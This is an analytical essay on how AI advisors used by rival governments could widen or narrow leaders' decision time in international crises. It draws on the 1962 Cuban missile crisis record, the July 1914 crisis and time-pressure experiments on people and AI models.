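# Decision Time in International Crises When Both Sides Consult AI Advisors

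## What decision time in a crisis is, and how AI could change it

An international crisis is a confrontation between states that could end in war. Decision time is the days or hours leaders have to find out what is happening, argue over what to do, learn what the other side wants and look for a way to back down. Governments already use AI in intelligence analysis and military planning, and their leaders may soon consult it directly. An AI advisor is a system that analyses a crisis and recommends actions, while leaders still make the decisions. It could give them more time by doing in minutes staff work that used to take a day. It could also leave them with less time, because the rival government has an advisor too and can make its next move sooner.

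### The century run ten times faster

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give the worry a vivid form in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on what would follow if AI took over most research and a hundred years of technological progress arrived in ten. They ask the reader to run the last century at that pace, starting in 1925. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926 and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis, the 1962 confrontation between the United States and the Soviet Union over Soviet missiles in Cuba, comes in late 1928 and lasts 31 hours instead of thirteen days. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Vasili Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine, has less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. (Robert Kennedy, the president's brother,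 thought that even a one-day limit would have pushed them onto a riskier course.)

Faster technology causes trouble when human thought, conversation and learning keep their old pace and many institutions keep their fixed schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this asymmetric acceleration. If everything sped up tenfold, including people, history would take the same course and finish earlier. They describe the asymmetric case as equivalent to technology moving at its historical speed while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

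AI could supply fast thinking, and the Forethought paper accepts that superintelligent advisors might help a good deal, but it gives reasons to expect only partial help. People still have to read the advice, believe it and persuade their colleagues, which they can do only as fast as human thought and institutional schedules allow. Procurement rules or data privacy concerns could keep officials from using the best systems when they need them. Leaders with little experience of such a system may distrust it, or may follow only the advice they already like, much as they now choose human advisors partly for loyalty.

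The 31-hour figure is an assumption, reached by dividing thirteen days by ten. Faster technological progress would bring crises closer together and give leaders less time to understand new weapons, but it would not automatically make any single crisis ten times shorter, since ships, for example, would still have to cross an ocean. How much a given crisis shortens depends on what determines its pace.

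### Crisis, deadline and decision cycle

Political scientists treat limited time as part of what makes something a crisis. Brecher and Wilkenfeld (2007), in *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004*, define a foreign policy crisis as a situation in which a state's highest-level decision-makers perceive a threat to basic values, finite time in which to respond, and a high probability of involvement in military hostilities. The current edition of their dataset, *Version 16*, covers 512 international crises between 1918 and 2021, with 1,131 entries for the states that took part.

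Because decision time depends on what leaders perceive, they can be wrong about how long they have, and a forecast can change their estimate even when nothing has changed on the ground. If an AI advisor predicts that a rival will attack in three days, it creates time pressure even if the prediction is wrong. The two sides can also perceive different amounts of time. In 1999, using an earlier version of the International Crisis Behavior Project data, Hewitt and Wilkenfeld found 109 one-sided crises, in which one government believed it was in a crisis and its adversary did not.

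A deadline is the moment after which an important option is lost or waiting becomes much more harmful. It may come when an ultimatum runs out, a missile site becomes operational, or a rival finishes moving its troops. For a decision to use nuclear weapons, the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* gives a range from minutes, when a state plans to launch on warning of an attack, to days or weeks. Some deadlines are set by physics, such as the flight time of a missile. Many others come from one side's threats or its beliefs about the other, and those are easier to move.

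Before the deadline, each side goes through several decision cycles, each a round of observing, analysing, deciding and acting. The idea comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, whose version is the observe-orient-decide-act loop. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a paper on the different meanings of "military AI", uses Boyd's loop to explain the value of decision-support systems, which are model-based platforms that process data to assist a decision-maker. Such systems date back to the 1970s. Older ones relied on elaborate decision trees, while newer ones learn patterns from large amounts of data.

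Boyd cared about speed relative to the opponent. According to *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*, a side that gets "inside" its opponent's cycle forces the opponent to observe, orient and decide again, because the situation changes before the opponent can act. This is the aim in war, but it is less clearly useful in a crisis, where a government that wants the other side to back down usually needs that side's leaders to finish deliberating.

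### The deliberation window

The time to the deadline is not all thinking time. Agencies have to collect satellite images and intercepted messages. Analysts have to turn these into an assessment and a set of options. Reports travel up to the leaders and orders travel down, and whatever the leaders choose takes time to carry out. The deliberation window is what remains for leaders to think and consult:

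window = time to deadline − (sensing + analysis + communication + execution)

Much of crisis management happens in this remainder. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), a paper on AI models in wargames, notes that crisis bargaining often requires leaders to see the situation from their opponents' perspective, or to slow a problem down until tempers cool. It therefore counts AI's speed as a possible weakness.

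An example with invented numbers shows how AI can change both parts of the subtraction. Suppose a government has 240 hours before its deadline and the four items in the brackets take up 60, leaving its leaders a window of 180 hours to deliberate. An AI advisor then cuts those 60 hours to 20, which widens the window to 220. But the rival has AI too and uses it to prepare its forces faster, so the deadline now falls after 72 hours and the window shrinks to 52.

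| Illustrative case | Time to deadline | Overhead | Deliberation window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side uses AI | 240 hours | 60 hours | 180 hours |
| Only one's own side uses AI | 240 hours | 20 hours | 220 hours |
| Only the rival uses AI | 72 hours | 60 hours | 12 hours |
| Both sides use AI | 72 hours | 20 hours | 52 hours |

A government's own AI tends to lengthen the time it has to decide, while its rival's AI tends to shorten it. In this example, a government's own system adds 40 hours whatever the rival does, but those hours matter far more against a fast rival, where they increase decision time from 12 hours to 52. Both governments therefore have a strong reason to acquire a system. If their positions are symmetrical, each ends up with 52 hours, compared with 180 if neither had acquired one.

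Faster staff work can save at most the overhead, which is 60 hours here, while a faster rival can in principle take away all 240 hours. If the rival's preparations bring the deadline forward by more than 40 hours, to below 200, the leaders have less time than they had before anyone used AI.

These are only tendencies, and each can reverse. In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) imagine an AI adviser with a virtual seat on the US National Security Council, facing adversaries who may have one too. They conclude that the adviser could save time on analysis but could also slow decisions, because someone has to weigh and check its output. A rival may also let a deadline pass if its AI advises that waiting is safe.

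The subtraction also simplifies a real crisis by treating the steps as sequential, when leaders keep talking while satellites are still collecting data. Execution time also depends on the option. Aircraft may be able to strike within hours of an order, while a negotiated withdrawal takes days to arrange, so each option has its own decision window, and the slowest options expire first. Leaders may not be able to use the whole window for thinking, since fifty-two hours include about two nights.

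### Faster events, faster analysis, faster action

The claim that AI "speeds up" a crisis can mean three things, each with a different effect on the window. Faster events bring the deadline closer. Faster analysis cuts the overhead and leaves leaders more of the remaining time. Faster action shortens execution for the side that has it, so that side can decide later, while the other side faces faster events.

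The best-documented speed-up so far is in choosing targets. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), a study of how far people trust machine advice, describes the American military's use of the Maven Smart System, a platform that gathers and sorts battlefield data. Before 2026, units such as the 18th Airborne Corps used it to perform about as well with twenty people as a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand in the Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used it to bring senior commanders the information they needed for decisions within minutes, rather than hours or days. To the extent that this faster analysis led to earlier strikes, events also moved faster for the Iranian side.

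It is weaker evidence about presidents and cabinets. Those commanders were choosing targets in a war that had already begun, and a leader deciding whether to start one needs different information. The evidence applies even less to nuclear decisions. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and giving nuclear uses lower priority.

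Speed also has a threshold, machine speed, at which computers set the pace and a person can no longer review each step. Analysis can run at machine speed without taking anything away from the leaders, because a finished assessment can wait until somebody reads it, whereas a finished action has already taken effect.

### Advice and delegation

How much time a leader loses when machines speed up therefore depends on what the leader has handed over to them. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, distinguish two ways AI could enter a state's decision to go to war. A decision-support system gives predictions or recommendations, and people make the final decision. An automated self-defence system works out a response and carries it out, for example against a cyberattack or in an encounter between uncrewed submarines. The second is delegation, which means letting a system act without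 a human decision on each action. Amoroso et al. make the same distinction, based on the powers that a system's design leaves to people. They can accept, revise or reject advice from a decision-support system, but an autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, can select and engage targets without them.

The line between an AI system that advises and one that decides is clear in design but can blur in use. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, found this in military targeting, where much depends on how a force deploys the system. Lack of time is one reason the line blurs. If a leader needs three hours to examine a recommendation but has ten minutes, she can only approve or reject it without examining it fully, even if the system was designed to let her revise it. Erskine and Miller warn that this can happen even when a human formally stays "in the loop", because faster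 decision cycles leave less room for oversight, and the leader may end up endorsing outputs that she can neither understand nor check.

Keeping humans in charge does not necessarily give them enough time to think. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, but their agreement did not address how long a person would have to decide.

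### Two hypotheses

Even if the AI advisors on both sides do what their governments want, speed could do harm as well as good. The harm would come from the way the two sides' systems affect each other's deadlines.

The narrowing hypothesis is that AI shortens the deadline by more hours than it saves in staff work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists less time for crisis decisions as one effect of an AI race between states, and says this raises the further danger of delegating nuclear launch decisions. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* likewise predicts that AI-enabled warfare will leave less time for meaningful human judgment. The political scientist Michael Horowitz writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that as conventional war gets faster, leaders may fear losing so quickly that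 they will have no time for a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons.

Under the widening hypothesis, AI adds more decision time than it takes away. Horowitz also makes this case, arguing that if algorithms recognise a missile launch sooner, they could "buy back time" for the person who has to respond and give that person a better chance of spotting a false alarm. He adds that governments have strong reasons to keep control over escalation, and that the known risks of AI may make them more careful about where they use it.

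The hypotheses differ on the size of two effects that can both be real. Horowitz thinks there are logical arguments for either side in the case of nuclear forces, and that militaries began bringing AI into these systems too recently for evidence to settle the question.

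## How thirteen days were used in October 1962

The best evidence on how leaders use their time in a crisis comes from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Michael Dobbs, in *Why We Should Still Study the Cuban Missile Crisis*, calls it the best-documented case of a president making decisions in supreme national danger, though he also finds many accounts of it incomplete or inaccurate. President Kennedy secretly taped many of the meetings, and officials took minutes of others. The records that Naftali and Zelikow (2001) edited for publication in *The Presidential Recordings* make it possible to follow almost day by day how he and his advisers used the time.

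The thirteen days ran from Tuesday 16 October, when Kennedy saw photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba, to Sunday 28 October, when Moscow agreed to remove the missiles. About 288 hours passed between the first morning and the last. The Americans kept their discovery secret for roughly the first 154 hours, until Kennedy announced it on television at 7 p.m. on 22 October. Both governments knew they were in a crisis for the remaining 134 hours or so.

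### From an air strike to a blockade

An American U-2 spy plane photographed western Cuba on Sunday 14 October. Analysts reported the missile sites late on Monday, and Kennedy saw the pictures early on Tuesday, according to the University of Virginia Press' *Introduction to The Presidential Recordings of John F. Kennedy, Volume 4*. His first inclination was to bomb the sites. Theodore Sorensen, his counsel and speechwriter, later wrote that a "surgical" air strike appealed to almost everyone at first, including the president on Tuesday and Wednesday. Alexander George quotes this in *The Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962*, where he explains how Kennedy came to choose a blockade. Support for a strike shrank over the following days but never disappeared.

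A good part of Tuesday evening's meeting, which Naftali and Zelikow transcribe from tape in *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, was about whether the evidence was sound. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, asked General Carter of the CIA how anyone knew what the missiles were and how far they could fly. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, had spent part of the day trying to prove that they were not medium-range missiles, and had failed. Carter thought the missiles could be fully operational within two weeks, and one of them much sooner. (George gives the estimate as about ten days.) Carter also thought, wrongly, that they used solid fuel.

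McNamara then outlined three courses. The United States could approach Fidel Castro and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, politically; it could watch Cuba openly and blockade any further offensive weapons; or it could attack. Kennedy eventually chose the second, which McNamara had outlined within about ten hours of the first briefing. According to the Kennedy Library's *Off the Record Meeting on Cuba* (1996), many of the participants went to the State Department after the meeting and talked until about eleven.

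The tape also records McNamara telling Kennedy that even a limited strike required a decision on Friday at the earliest, with the attack on Saturday. General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted two or three more days of photography first and saw "no hurry in our book". If Kennedy had decided on Tuesday evening to attack, he would still have had more than three days to change his mind, which matters for any claim about what a faster crisis would have done.

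Kennedy spent most of Wednesday campaigning in Connecticut. On Thursday he attended an awards ceremony and a cabinet meeting on the budget, keeping to his published schedule so that the press would suspect nothing, as Naftali and Zelikow describe. Secrecy gave him time to think, but these engagements took up some of it.

On Thursday, Kennedy and his advisers discussed the series of events that might follow a strike, in a conversation that the History News Network's *October 18, 1962* reconstructs from the tapes. Kennedy expected Khrushchev to respond by seizing West Berlin. Taylor said the American troops there would fight, Kennedy said the Soviets would overrun them, and Taylor said the next step was general war. Kennedy wanted to know which action would make a nuclear exchange less likely. His advisers thought a blockade required a declaration of war, but he disagreed. Around midnight,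 alone in the Oval Office, he recorded that he preferred "a limited blockade for a limited purpose".

That night most of the group seemed to favour a blockade, but on Friday they disagreed again. Bundy had slept badly and now wanted an air strike, because he thought decisive action would confront the world with an accomplished fact. The Joint Chiefs recommended a massive strike without warning. Before leaving on another campaign trip, Kennedy asked Bundy to keep the strike option open. The others split into working groups, one for each plan, and met into the night. Government lawyers settled a question that had worried the group on Thursday, finding that a blockade did not need a declaration of war and that the Organization of American States, the regional body, could authorise it. By the end of the day the blockade had more support, but its supporters disagreed about its purpose. McNamara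 saw it as an opening to negotiations, while others wanted to attach an ultimatum.

Kennedy came back early and chose on Saturday afternoon, in a meeting that lasted from 2:30 to 5:10. Part of the supposed deadline had passed by then, because some missiles were already operational. According to the minutes of the National Security Council (1962), there were sixteen of these, all medium-range, and they could be launched about eighteen hours after an order. According to the CIA's script for the same briefing, which Naftali and Zelikow print, the Soviets could probably fire eight missiles that day. The two figures may describe the same sites, since analysts expected each launcher to have a second missile. The remaining medium-range sites needed about another week, and the first longer-range ones would not be ready until December.

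Taylor argued that this was the last chance to destroy the missiles before the Soviets camouflaged them. McNamara replied that a strike would destroy two-thirds of them at best, kill several thousand Russians, and probably lead to an invasion. He admitted that a blockade would be slow and might make the United States look weak. Kennedy agreed that the threat was growing every day but chose the blockade, a little over a hundred hours after seeing the photographs. He also ordered preparations that would let him attack the missile sites by Monday or Tuesday.

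A strike became more dangerous once the first missiles were ready, but both options were still available the next day, so the missiles' readiness was not a strict deadline. The risk of waiting rose with time, and Kennedy had some discretion over how much of it to accept.

### Giving Khrushchev time

In his speech on Monday 22 October, Kennedy demanded the removal of the missiles but set no deadline. He then introduced the blockade, which the administration called a quarantine, in small steps. He waited for the Organization of American States to vote on Tuesday before issuing the formal proclamation, which took effect on Wednesday morning. On Tuesday evening, when Soviet ships still seemed to be heading for Cuba, the British ambassador suggested moving the interception line closer to the island to give Moscow more time to think. Kennedy moved it from 800 miles to 500. The navy had wanted the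 longer distance to keep its ships out of reach of fighter aircraft based in Cuba.

On Wednesday, about twenty-five minutes after the quarantine began, the White House heard that some of the Soviet ships had stopped. Kennedy ordered the navy not to intercept any ships for the time being, to give others a chance to turn back. The navy let a Soviet tanker, the *Bucharest*, through after it identified itself. On Friday, the navy boarded its first vessel, the Panamanian-owned, Lebanese-registered *Marucla*. Kennedy had chosen it carefully because it was carrying Soviet cargo but was not a Soviet ship. George interprets these steps as a way of dividing one large decision into several smaller ones, which slowed events and kept them under the president's control.

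Kennedy did not accept every proposal for delay, though. On Wednesday the UN secretary-general, U Thant, proposed a pause of two to three weeks, in which the Soviet Union would stop shipping arms and the United States would suspend the quarantine. Khrushchev accepted at once. Kennedy refused because work on the missile sites could have continued during the pause, which would have weakened his bargaining position. The following day U Thant asked only that Soviet ships stay away from the quarantine line for a short time and that the Americans try to avoid a confrontation. Both leaders agreed. Welch and Blight (1987) point out in *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis* that this also let Khrushchev hold his ships back at the request of the UN rather than on American orders.

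The terms of the settlement arrived in three messages over two days. On Friday 26 October Khrushchev sent a long private letter suggesting that Soviet military specialists would have no reason to stay in Cuba if the United States promised not to invade. The same day an official at the Soviet embassy gave John Scali, an American television reporter, a clearer version in which the Soviet Union would remove its missiles if the United States ended the quarantine and pledged not to invade. On Saturday, before Kennedy had replied, a second letter added the demand that the United States remove its own missiles from Turkey, where it had fifteen ageing Jupiters under NATO command.

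Kennedy's advisers spent much of Saturday arguing over which letter to answer, and decided to accept the first and ignore the second. At 7:45 that evening the president's brother Robert, the attorney general, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. He offered the public pledge and said privately that the missiles in Turkey would be gone soon after the crisis, although this could not be part of a formal exchange. He also said that the Americans needed an answer the next day, which left Khrushchev one day to decide after Kennedy had spent eleven days extending the time available. Moscow's acceptance reached Washington by radio broadcast at about nine on Sunday morning, and within three hours workmen were taking the sites apart.

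### What the time was for

John and Robert Kennedy each said later, separately and in slightly different terms, that having to decide within a day would have been dangerous.

In a television interview on 17 December 1962, seven weeks after the settlement, John Kennedy said that if he and his advisers had been forced to act on the Wednesday, in the first 24 hours, they probably would not have chosen "as prudently as we finally did" when they decided on the quarantine (American Presidency Project, *Television and Radio Interview*, 1962). He said the fifteen or so people he consulted had frequently changed their views over five or six days, because every course had so many disadvantages and each might lead to nuclear war.

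In his posthumous *A Memoir of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Robert Kennedy puts more weight on privacy. He thought it essential that the group could work quietly, and that with a public debate, or only twenty-four hours to decide, its course would have been "quite different and filled with far greater risks". He added that, perhaps surprisingly, leaders do have time to deliberate in most great crises, and that they should use it.

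Both Kennedy brothers were talking mainly about the secret first week, when the Americans argued with each other. The Americans spent most of the second week waiting for the Soviets. An AI advisor would have helped with some of this but made little difference to the rest.

An AI advisor would probably have helped most with finding facts. Film shot on Sunday reached the president on Tuesday, and a system that interprets images in minutes could have saved much of that time. It might also have caught the mistake about the fuel. But faster analysis would not have filled several gaps in the evidence. Clouds hid much of central and eastern Cuba. No U-2 had photographed the island between 29 August and 14 October, partly because of the weather and partly because officials did not want to draw fire from the new anti-aircraft missiles. Nobody could establish whether nuclear warheads had arrived. Better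 analysis could also have made the leaders feel they had less time. If Carter had been able to say on Tuesday that several missiles would be ready by the weekend, the case for attacking at once would have been stronger.

Inventing options is the next best candidate for speeding up. The advisers raised the idea of a blockade on the first day but did not find out until Friday whether it needed a declaration of war, which a good legal research system could determine in about an hour. Faster work might also have exposed a gap in the plan. George argues that in seven days of intense work the advisers never worked out how a blockade, which stops new missiles from arriving, would remove the ones already in Cuba. They had only a vague idea of adding more pressure later. An AI advisor that repeatedly raised the question would have been useful.

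It is harder to guess what such an advisor would have recommended. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* argues that a system trained on the American doctrine of 1962 might well have favoured destroying the missiles before they became operational, as almost all of Kennedy's advisers did at first. The article is about machines with the power to decide, and it allows that a very good system might have advised restraint. A system that only advises is less worrying, but a polished case for the air strike, ready by Tuesday lunchtime, could still have strengthened a preference that the group gave up when it had to work through the details itself.

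Sorensen's change of mind shows how that happened. Some supporters of the air strike hoped that a warning alone would make Khrushchev withdraw, so Sorensen tried to write one. However many peaceful assurances he included, the letter remained an ultimatum that no great power could accept, and he turned away from the strike. An AI system could have produced fifty drafts in the time he took to write one, and told him that none of them worked. He might have believed it, but he was convinced by failing to write an acceptable letter himself, and he then had to persuade his colleagues. Better arguments can help people change their minds faster, but only to a limited extent, and groups reach that limit early.

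Letting the opponent reconsider depends even less on one's own analysis. The days between Kennedy's speech and the first boarding gave Khrushchev time to absorb that the Americans knew about the missiles, decide whether Kennedy meant what he said, send new orders to ships at sea, and find an explanation he could give to his colleagues and to Castro. A Soviet AI advisor might have helped him judge Kennedy's intent sooner, but an American one could at most have helped Kennedy estimate how long Khrushchev needed.

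The private bargain is the clearest case in which analysis could not have saved time, because the Americans knew the likely concession a week before they made it. On Friday 19 October McNamara already thought the United States would have to give up at least its missile bases in Turkey and Italy. The next day Kennedy agreed that they would have to acknowledge they were willing to remove those missiles if the Soviets raised the issue, but he refused to open with the offer. In George's reading, Kennedy thought Khrushchev would ask for far too much until something other than words had convinced him that the Americans were determined. Robert Kennedy told an aide that they would have to make a deal in the end but must not begin with concessions. An AI advisor that identified the settlement on the first afternoon would have been right, but Kennedy would probably still have waited until Saturday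 27 October to act on its advice.

### How good is the evidence?

The two remarks come from men who had just succeeded and had good reason to think well of their methods. Robert Kennedy's memoir needs particular care. Kennedy dictated it from diaries and recollections, and Sorensen edited it after his death. At a 1989 Moscow conference, Sorensen said he had cut passages stating explicitly that the missiles in Turkey were part of the deal. The memoir also makes Kennedy look like a more consistent opponent of force than the minutes do. On 19 October he argued that future generations would be better off if the United States faced the Soviet threat and decided to "eliminate it, now". The next day he said the crisis was the last chance to destroy Castro and the missiles, though he proposed starting with a blockade and attacking if the Soviets kept building.

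McNamara's memory also seems to have been selective. Naftali and Zelikow note that in a 1964 interview he could recite his arguments for and against the blockade but seemed to have forgotten that he had proposed trading the bases. George's account, written before most of the tapes became available, relies on Robert Kennedy for several scenes, including the ships stopping on Wednesday. These problems don't affect the main account of the first week, when the plan shifted from an air strike to a blockade, because it rests on tapes and minutes.

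Nobody can rerun October 1962 with a one-day limit, but John Kennedy offered something close to a comparison. When he briefed members of Congress on the Monday, several of them proposed a different course, and he thought they would have agreed with him had they gone through the same five days. Their reaction suggests that less time might have led to a different decision, since they were experienced politicians looking at the same evidence with only a short time to react. But they were not the people who had to make the decision, and they had no responsibility for the result.

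A one-day limit might not have led to an attack, because the aircraft could not go before Saturday. An early decision to strike would have started preparations for an attack that Kennedy could still have cancelled. The subtraction used to calculate the deliberation window counts slow execution only as a loss, but in this case it was also a safeguard. Forces that can strike within the hour let a leader act on a first idea before there is time to reconsider it.

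More time did not make everyone more cautious, either. Bundy became less cautious overnight. The group would probably have chosen a blockade if it had been forced to decide on Thursday evening, but by Friday morning that was less certain. A government can also have plenty of time and still decide badly. Kennedy cited the Bay of Pigs, the failed 1961 invasion of Cuba by American-backed exiles, which officials had planned for months. He said his advisers had been unanimous and wrong. His brother concluded that time is of little use unless people disagree in front of the president.

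The air strike might have worked. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who had advised Kennedy during the crisis, still believed in 1969 that it had been the only effective method and that Kennedy had been lucky, but evidence that has emerged since then counts against him. The Soviets had tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba, the extent of which the Americans did not know, and nearby Soviet submarines carried nuclear torpedoes. A strike could have given local commanders a reason to use them.

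Some of the delay helped nobody, because people cannot consider a message while they are still waiting for it. Khrushchev's second letter arrived before Kennedy had answered his first, and on Saturday some of Kennedy's advisers wanted to write back and ask which one he meant. On Tuesday evening Dobrynin apparently did not know what orders the Soviet ships had. A television reporter relayed a key proposal, and the acceptance was broadcast by radio because that was quicker than diplomatic channels. The two governments also concluded that such delays were unhelpful, and they set up a direct hotline in 1963.

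### The accidents that came with the time

A longer crisis also gives accidents more time to happen. On Saturday 27 October alone, an American U-2 on a routine air-sampling flight strayed over Siberia, and a surface-to-air missile shot down another over Cuba, killing its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. American warships also dropped small explosive charges that day near a Soviet submarine, B-59, to make it surface. The submarine was carrying a nuclear torpedo, and by later accounts from the crew, Vasili Arkhipov helped talk the captain out of firing it.

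Leaders on both sides had limited control over such encounters. General Thomas Power, who commanded the American nuclear bombers and missiles, sent the order for a higher alert in plain language instead of code, apparently so that the Soviets would read it. McNamara learned of this only in 1987, according to Welch and Blight. Even deliberate pressure could cause an accident. George, writing in the early 1970s, thought the navy's pursuit of Soviet submarines was probably what convinced Khrushchev to pull his ships back. If George was right, the campaign that did most to end the confrontation at sea also nearly set off a nuclear torpedo.

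This is the best argument for a short crisis, and a little arithmetic shows what it depends on. Suppose that each day of a crisis carries a 1% chance of an accident serious enough to start a war. The number is invented. The chance of at least one such accident in *d* days is then:

1 − 0.99^*d*

Over thirteen days that comes to about 12%. In the thought experiment that speeds up history tenfold, the crisis lasts 31 hours, so *d* is 1.3 and the chance falls to about 1.3%. This assumes that a day of the fast crisis is no more dangerous than a day of the slow one. But if everything happens ten times as fast, including the flights, interceptions and misunderstandings, then 1.3 days contain as many opportunities for an accident as the original 13.

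| Illustrative case | Length | Accident rate | Chance of at least one serious accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis at its 1962 pace | 13 days | 1% a day | about 12% |
| Shorter crisis, same accident rate | 31 hours | 1% a day | about 1.3% |
| Shorter crisis, accidents ten times as frequent | 31 hours | ten times higher | about 12% |

In the last case, the leaders lose nine-tenths of their thinking time without reducing the risk. A real crisis would fall somewhere between the second and third rows. Some risks grow with the length of the crisis, such as a tired crew or a faulty warning system during a long alert. Others arise with each encounter, so a shorter crisis reduces them only if it also has fewer encounters.

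The 1% is an illustrative figure that keeps the arithmetic simple. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1969) reports that John Kennedy put the chance of disaster at between one in three and one in two. Spread evenly over thirteen days, that would be 3% to 5% a day, though he was presumably including every route to war, even deliberate ones.

The danger was also not spread evenly. In the secret week, the main physical contact between the two sides was the U-2 flights, nine of them between the discovery and the decision to blockade. The alerts, ship encounters and submarine hunts came mostly after the speech. If all of the 12% fell in the 134 public hours, the risk was about 2.3% a day in that period and zero before it. In that case, shortening the first week would have deprived the Americans of most of their debate without preventing any accidents. Shortening the second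 would have reduced the danger, but it would also have given Khrushchev less time to make up his mind.

Time also affects what an accident leads to. By Robert Kennedy's account, when the group in the cabinet room learned of Anderson's death, they agreed almost unanimously to bomb the anti-aircraft sites early the next morning. The president held them back. He wanted proof that the Cubans or Soviets had shot the plane down rather than that it had crashed, and he said he was worried less about the first step of escalation than about the fourth and fifth. The attack did not happen, and by nine the next morning the crisis was nearly over. An automatic reprisal would have come before the settlement. If the crisis had moved ten times faster, the president would have had only minutes to think of these objections, while the same people urged him to attack.

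## How deadlines change the choices of people and of AI models

President Kennedy thought that he and his advisers would have chosen less prudently if they had had to act within a day. Researchers have studied the effect of time limits by hurrying ordinary people through an imaginary crisis and by having AI models play out much longer ones. Both the people and the models made more use of force under a time limit. A limit can leave a person less time to think, or it can make the consequences of waiting worse, and faster analysis helps only with the lack of thinking time.

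### Fifteen seconds to decide

Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer (2025), in *Shooting From the Hip*, asked 1,253 American adults to imagine being president. In the scenario, a hostile state has massed troops on the border of a smaller neighbour that matters to American trade and security. The hostile state is half as strong as the US forces in the region, has no nuclear weapons, and has ignored an American demand to withdraw. Participants could keep looking for a diplomatic solution or order aircraft from a nearby carrier to attack the hostile forces.

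The researchers randomly assigned each person to a fast or a slow version. In the fast version, people read that a rapid response was necessary and saw a timer counting down from 15 seconds. In the slow version, they read that they should weigh the advantages and disadvantages, and they could not answer until 30 seconds had passed. The fast group took an average of 7 seconds to answer, and the slow group took 43.

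The estimated probability of choosing the air strike was 21% in the slow group and 28% in the fast one. Half the participants also read that they had already threatened the challenger with significant military consequences, which put their reputation at stake. This also raised support for the strike, by an amount that the researchers could not distinguish statistically from the effect of hurry. They found no sign that the effect of hurry depended on whether people were hawkish, conservative or college-educated.

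The shift of seven percentage points is modest, and nearly three-quarters of the hurried participants still chose diplomacy. The experiment had no group that decided at its own pace, so the gap could come from hurry, from the enforced pause, or from both. Telling participants that a rapid response was necessary may also have made the situation seem more urgent, which would favour the only option that involved immediate action. Members of the public who spend seven seconds on a survey question are also in a very different position from a cabinet that has a day to decide. The researchers use time pressure to bring out gut reactions and do not claim that real leaders decide so fast.

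Rathbun and colleagues focus mainly on deterrence, which means discouraging an attack by showing that one will hit back. They argue that it comes more naturally from intuition than from the careful calculation to which scholars usually attribute it. They reason that in our evolutionary past, a person who retaliated without weighing the consequences was a more convincing opponent than one who stopped to think.

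Two further studies support this link, though neither involves a time limit. In a 2020 survey of 1,615 Americans, people who trusted their hunches were more likely to agree that the United States must demonstrate its resolve, and that when one nation falls to an aggressor its neighbours soon follow. How much respondents enjoyed hard thinking made no measurable difference. The other study examined officials' language in 142 million words of American foreign policy documents from the Cold War. Compared with words such as "examine" and "study", words such as "hunch" and "feel" were more closely associated with the vocabulary of deterrence and less closely with that of negotiation. This is the least convincing of the three results, because an official who proposes to study a question will often propose to discuss it in the same sentence, whatever his state of mind.

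The time-pressure method comes from experiments in which hurry had the opposite effect. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed* (Rand, Greene and Nowak, 2012) found that people who decided quickly put more of their own money into a common pot. That result is in doubt because 21 laboratories later repeated one of the experiments and found almost no difference overall.

If both effects are real, they are compatible, because hurry strengthens the first reaction, and the first reaction depends on the situation. A president whose demand has been defied faces an enemy, unlike someone sharing a pot of money with strangers. This explanation is consistent with October 1962, when Kennedy and most of his advisers were first inclined to bomb the missile sites in Cuba. It also suggests that hurry does the most harm just after a provocation, such as the loss of a reconnaissance plane, and might do little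 harm just after an offer to withdraw.

### What the historical record shows about time

Time pressure can also come from the leaders' own state of mind. In *The 1914 Case*, Holsti (1965) used the messages that European leaders exchanged before the First World War to study how stress affects their perception of time. He also compared how they viewed their own options with how they viewed those of allies and adversaries. He treated time pressure as a possible result of stress, while most discussions treat it as a cause. If stress does make time seem shorter, a leader may still feel rushed even when an AI advisor gains her an extra day.

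The July 1914 crisis shows that a long crisis does not necessarily bring restraint and can still leave some governments with a very short deliberation window. Thirty days passed between the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand on 28 June and Austria-Hungary's declaration of war on Serbia, more than twice the length of the Cuban missile crisis. Austria-Hungary took more than three weeks to prepare its ultimatum, then gave Serbia 48 hours to answer. A few days later, Germany gave Russia 12 hours. Austria-Hungary used its period of secrecy mainly to prepare a confrontation, while Kennedy used his to debate whether to attack and set no deadline when he went public.

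Statistics on larger numbers of crises might show whether slower replies are calmer, but most datasets record what each side did, not how quickly. Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis*, studied 300 crises between 1963 and 2019. They classed the act that started each crisis, the threatened state's reply, and the challenger's answer to that reply as violent or non-violent.

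Beardsley and colleagues found that governments were more likely to answer violence with violence when the stakes were low, as in a border clash that neither side expected to spread. In 36 crises, all three moves were violent although the actors perceived little threat. Governments were more reluctant to hit back when an opponent had a great deal to lose. The researchers had expected a different pattern, in which governments answered restraint with restraint when the stakes were high. They call their finding speculative, and only five of their 18 hypotheses held up. Still, a fast violent reply may come from confidence that the fight will stay small, not from panic.

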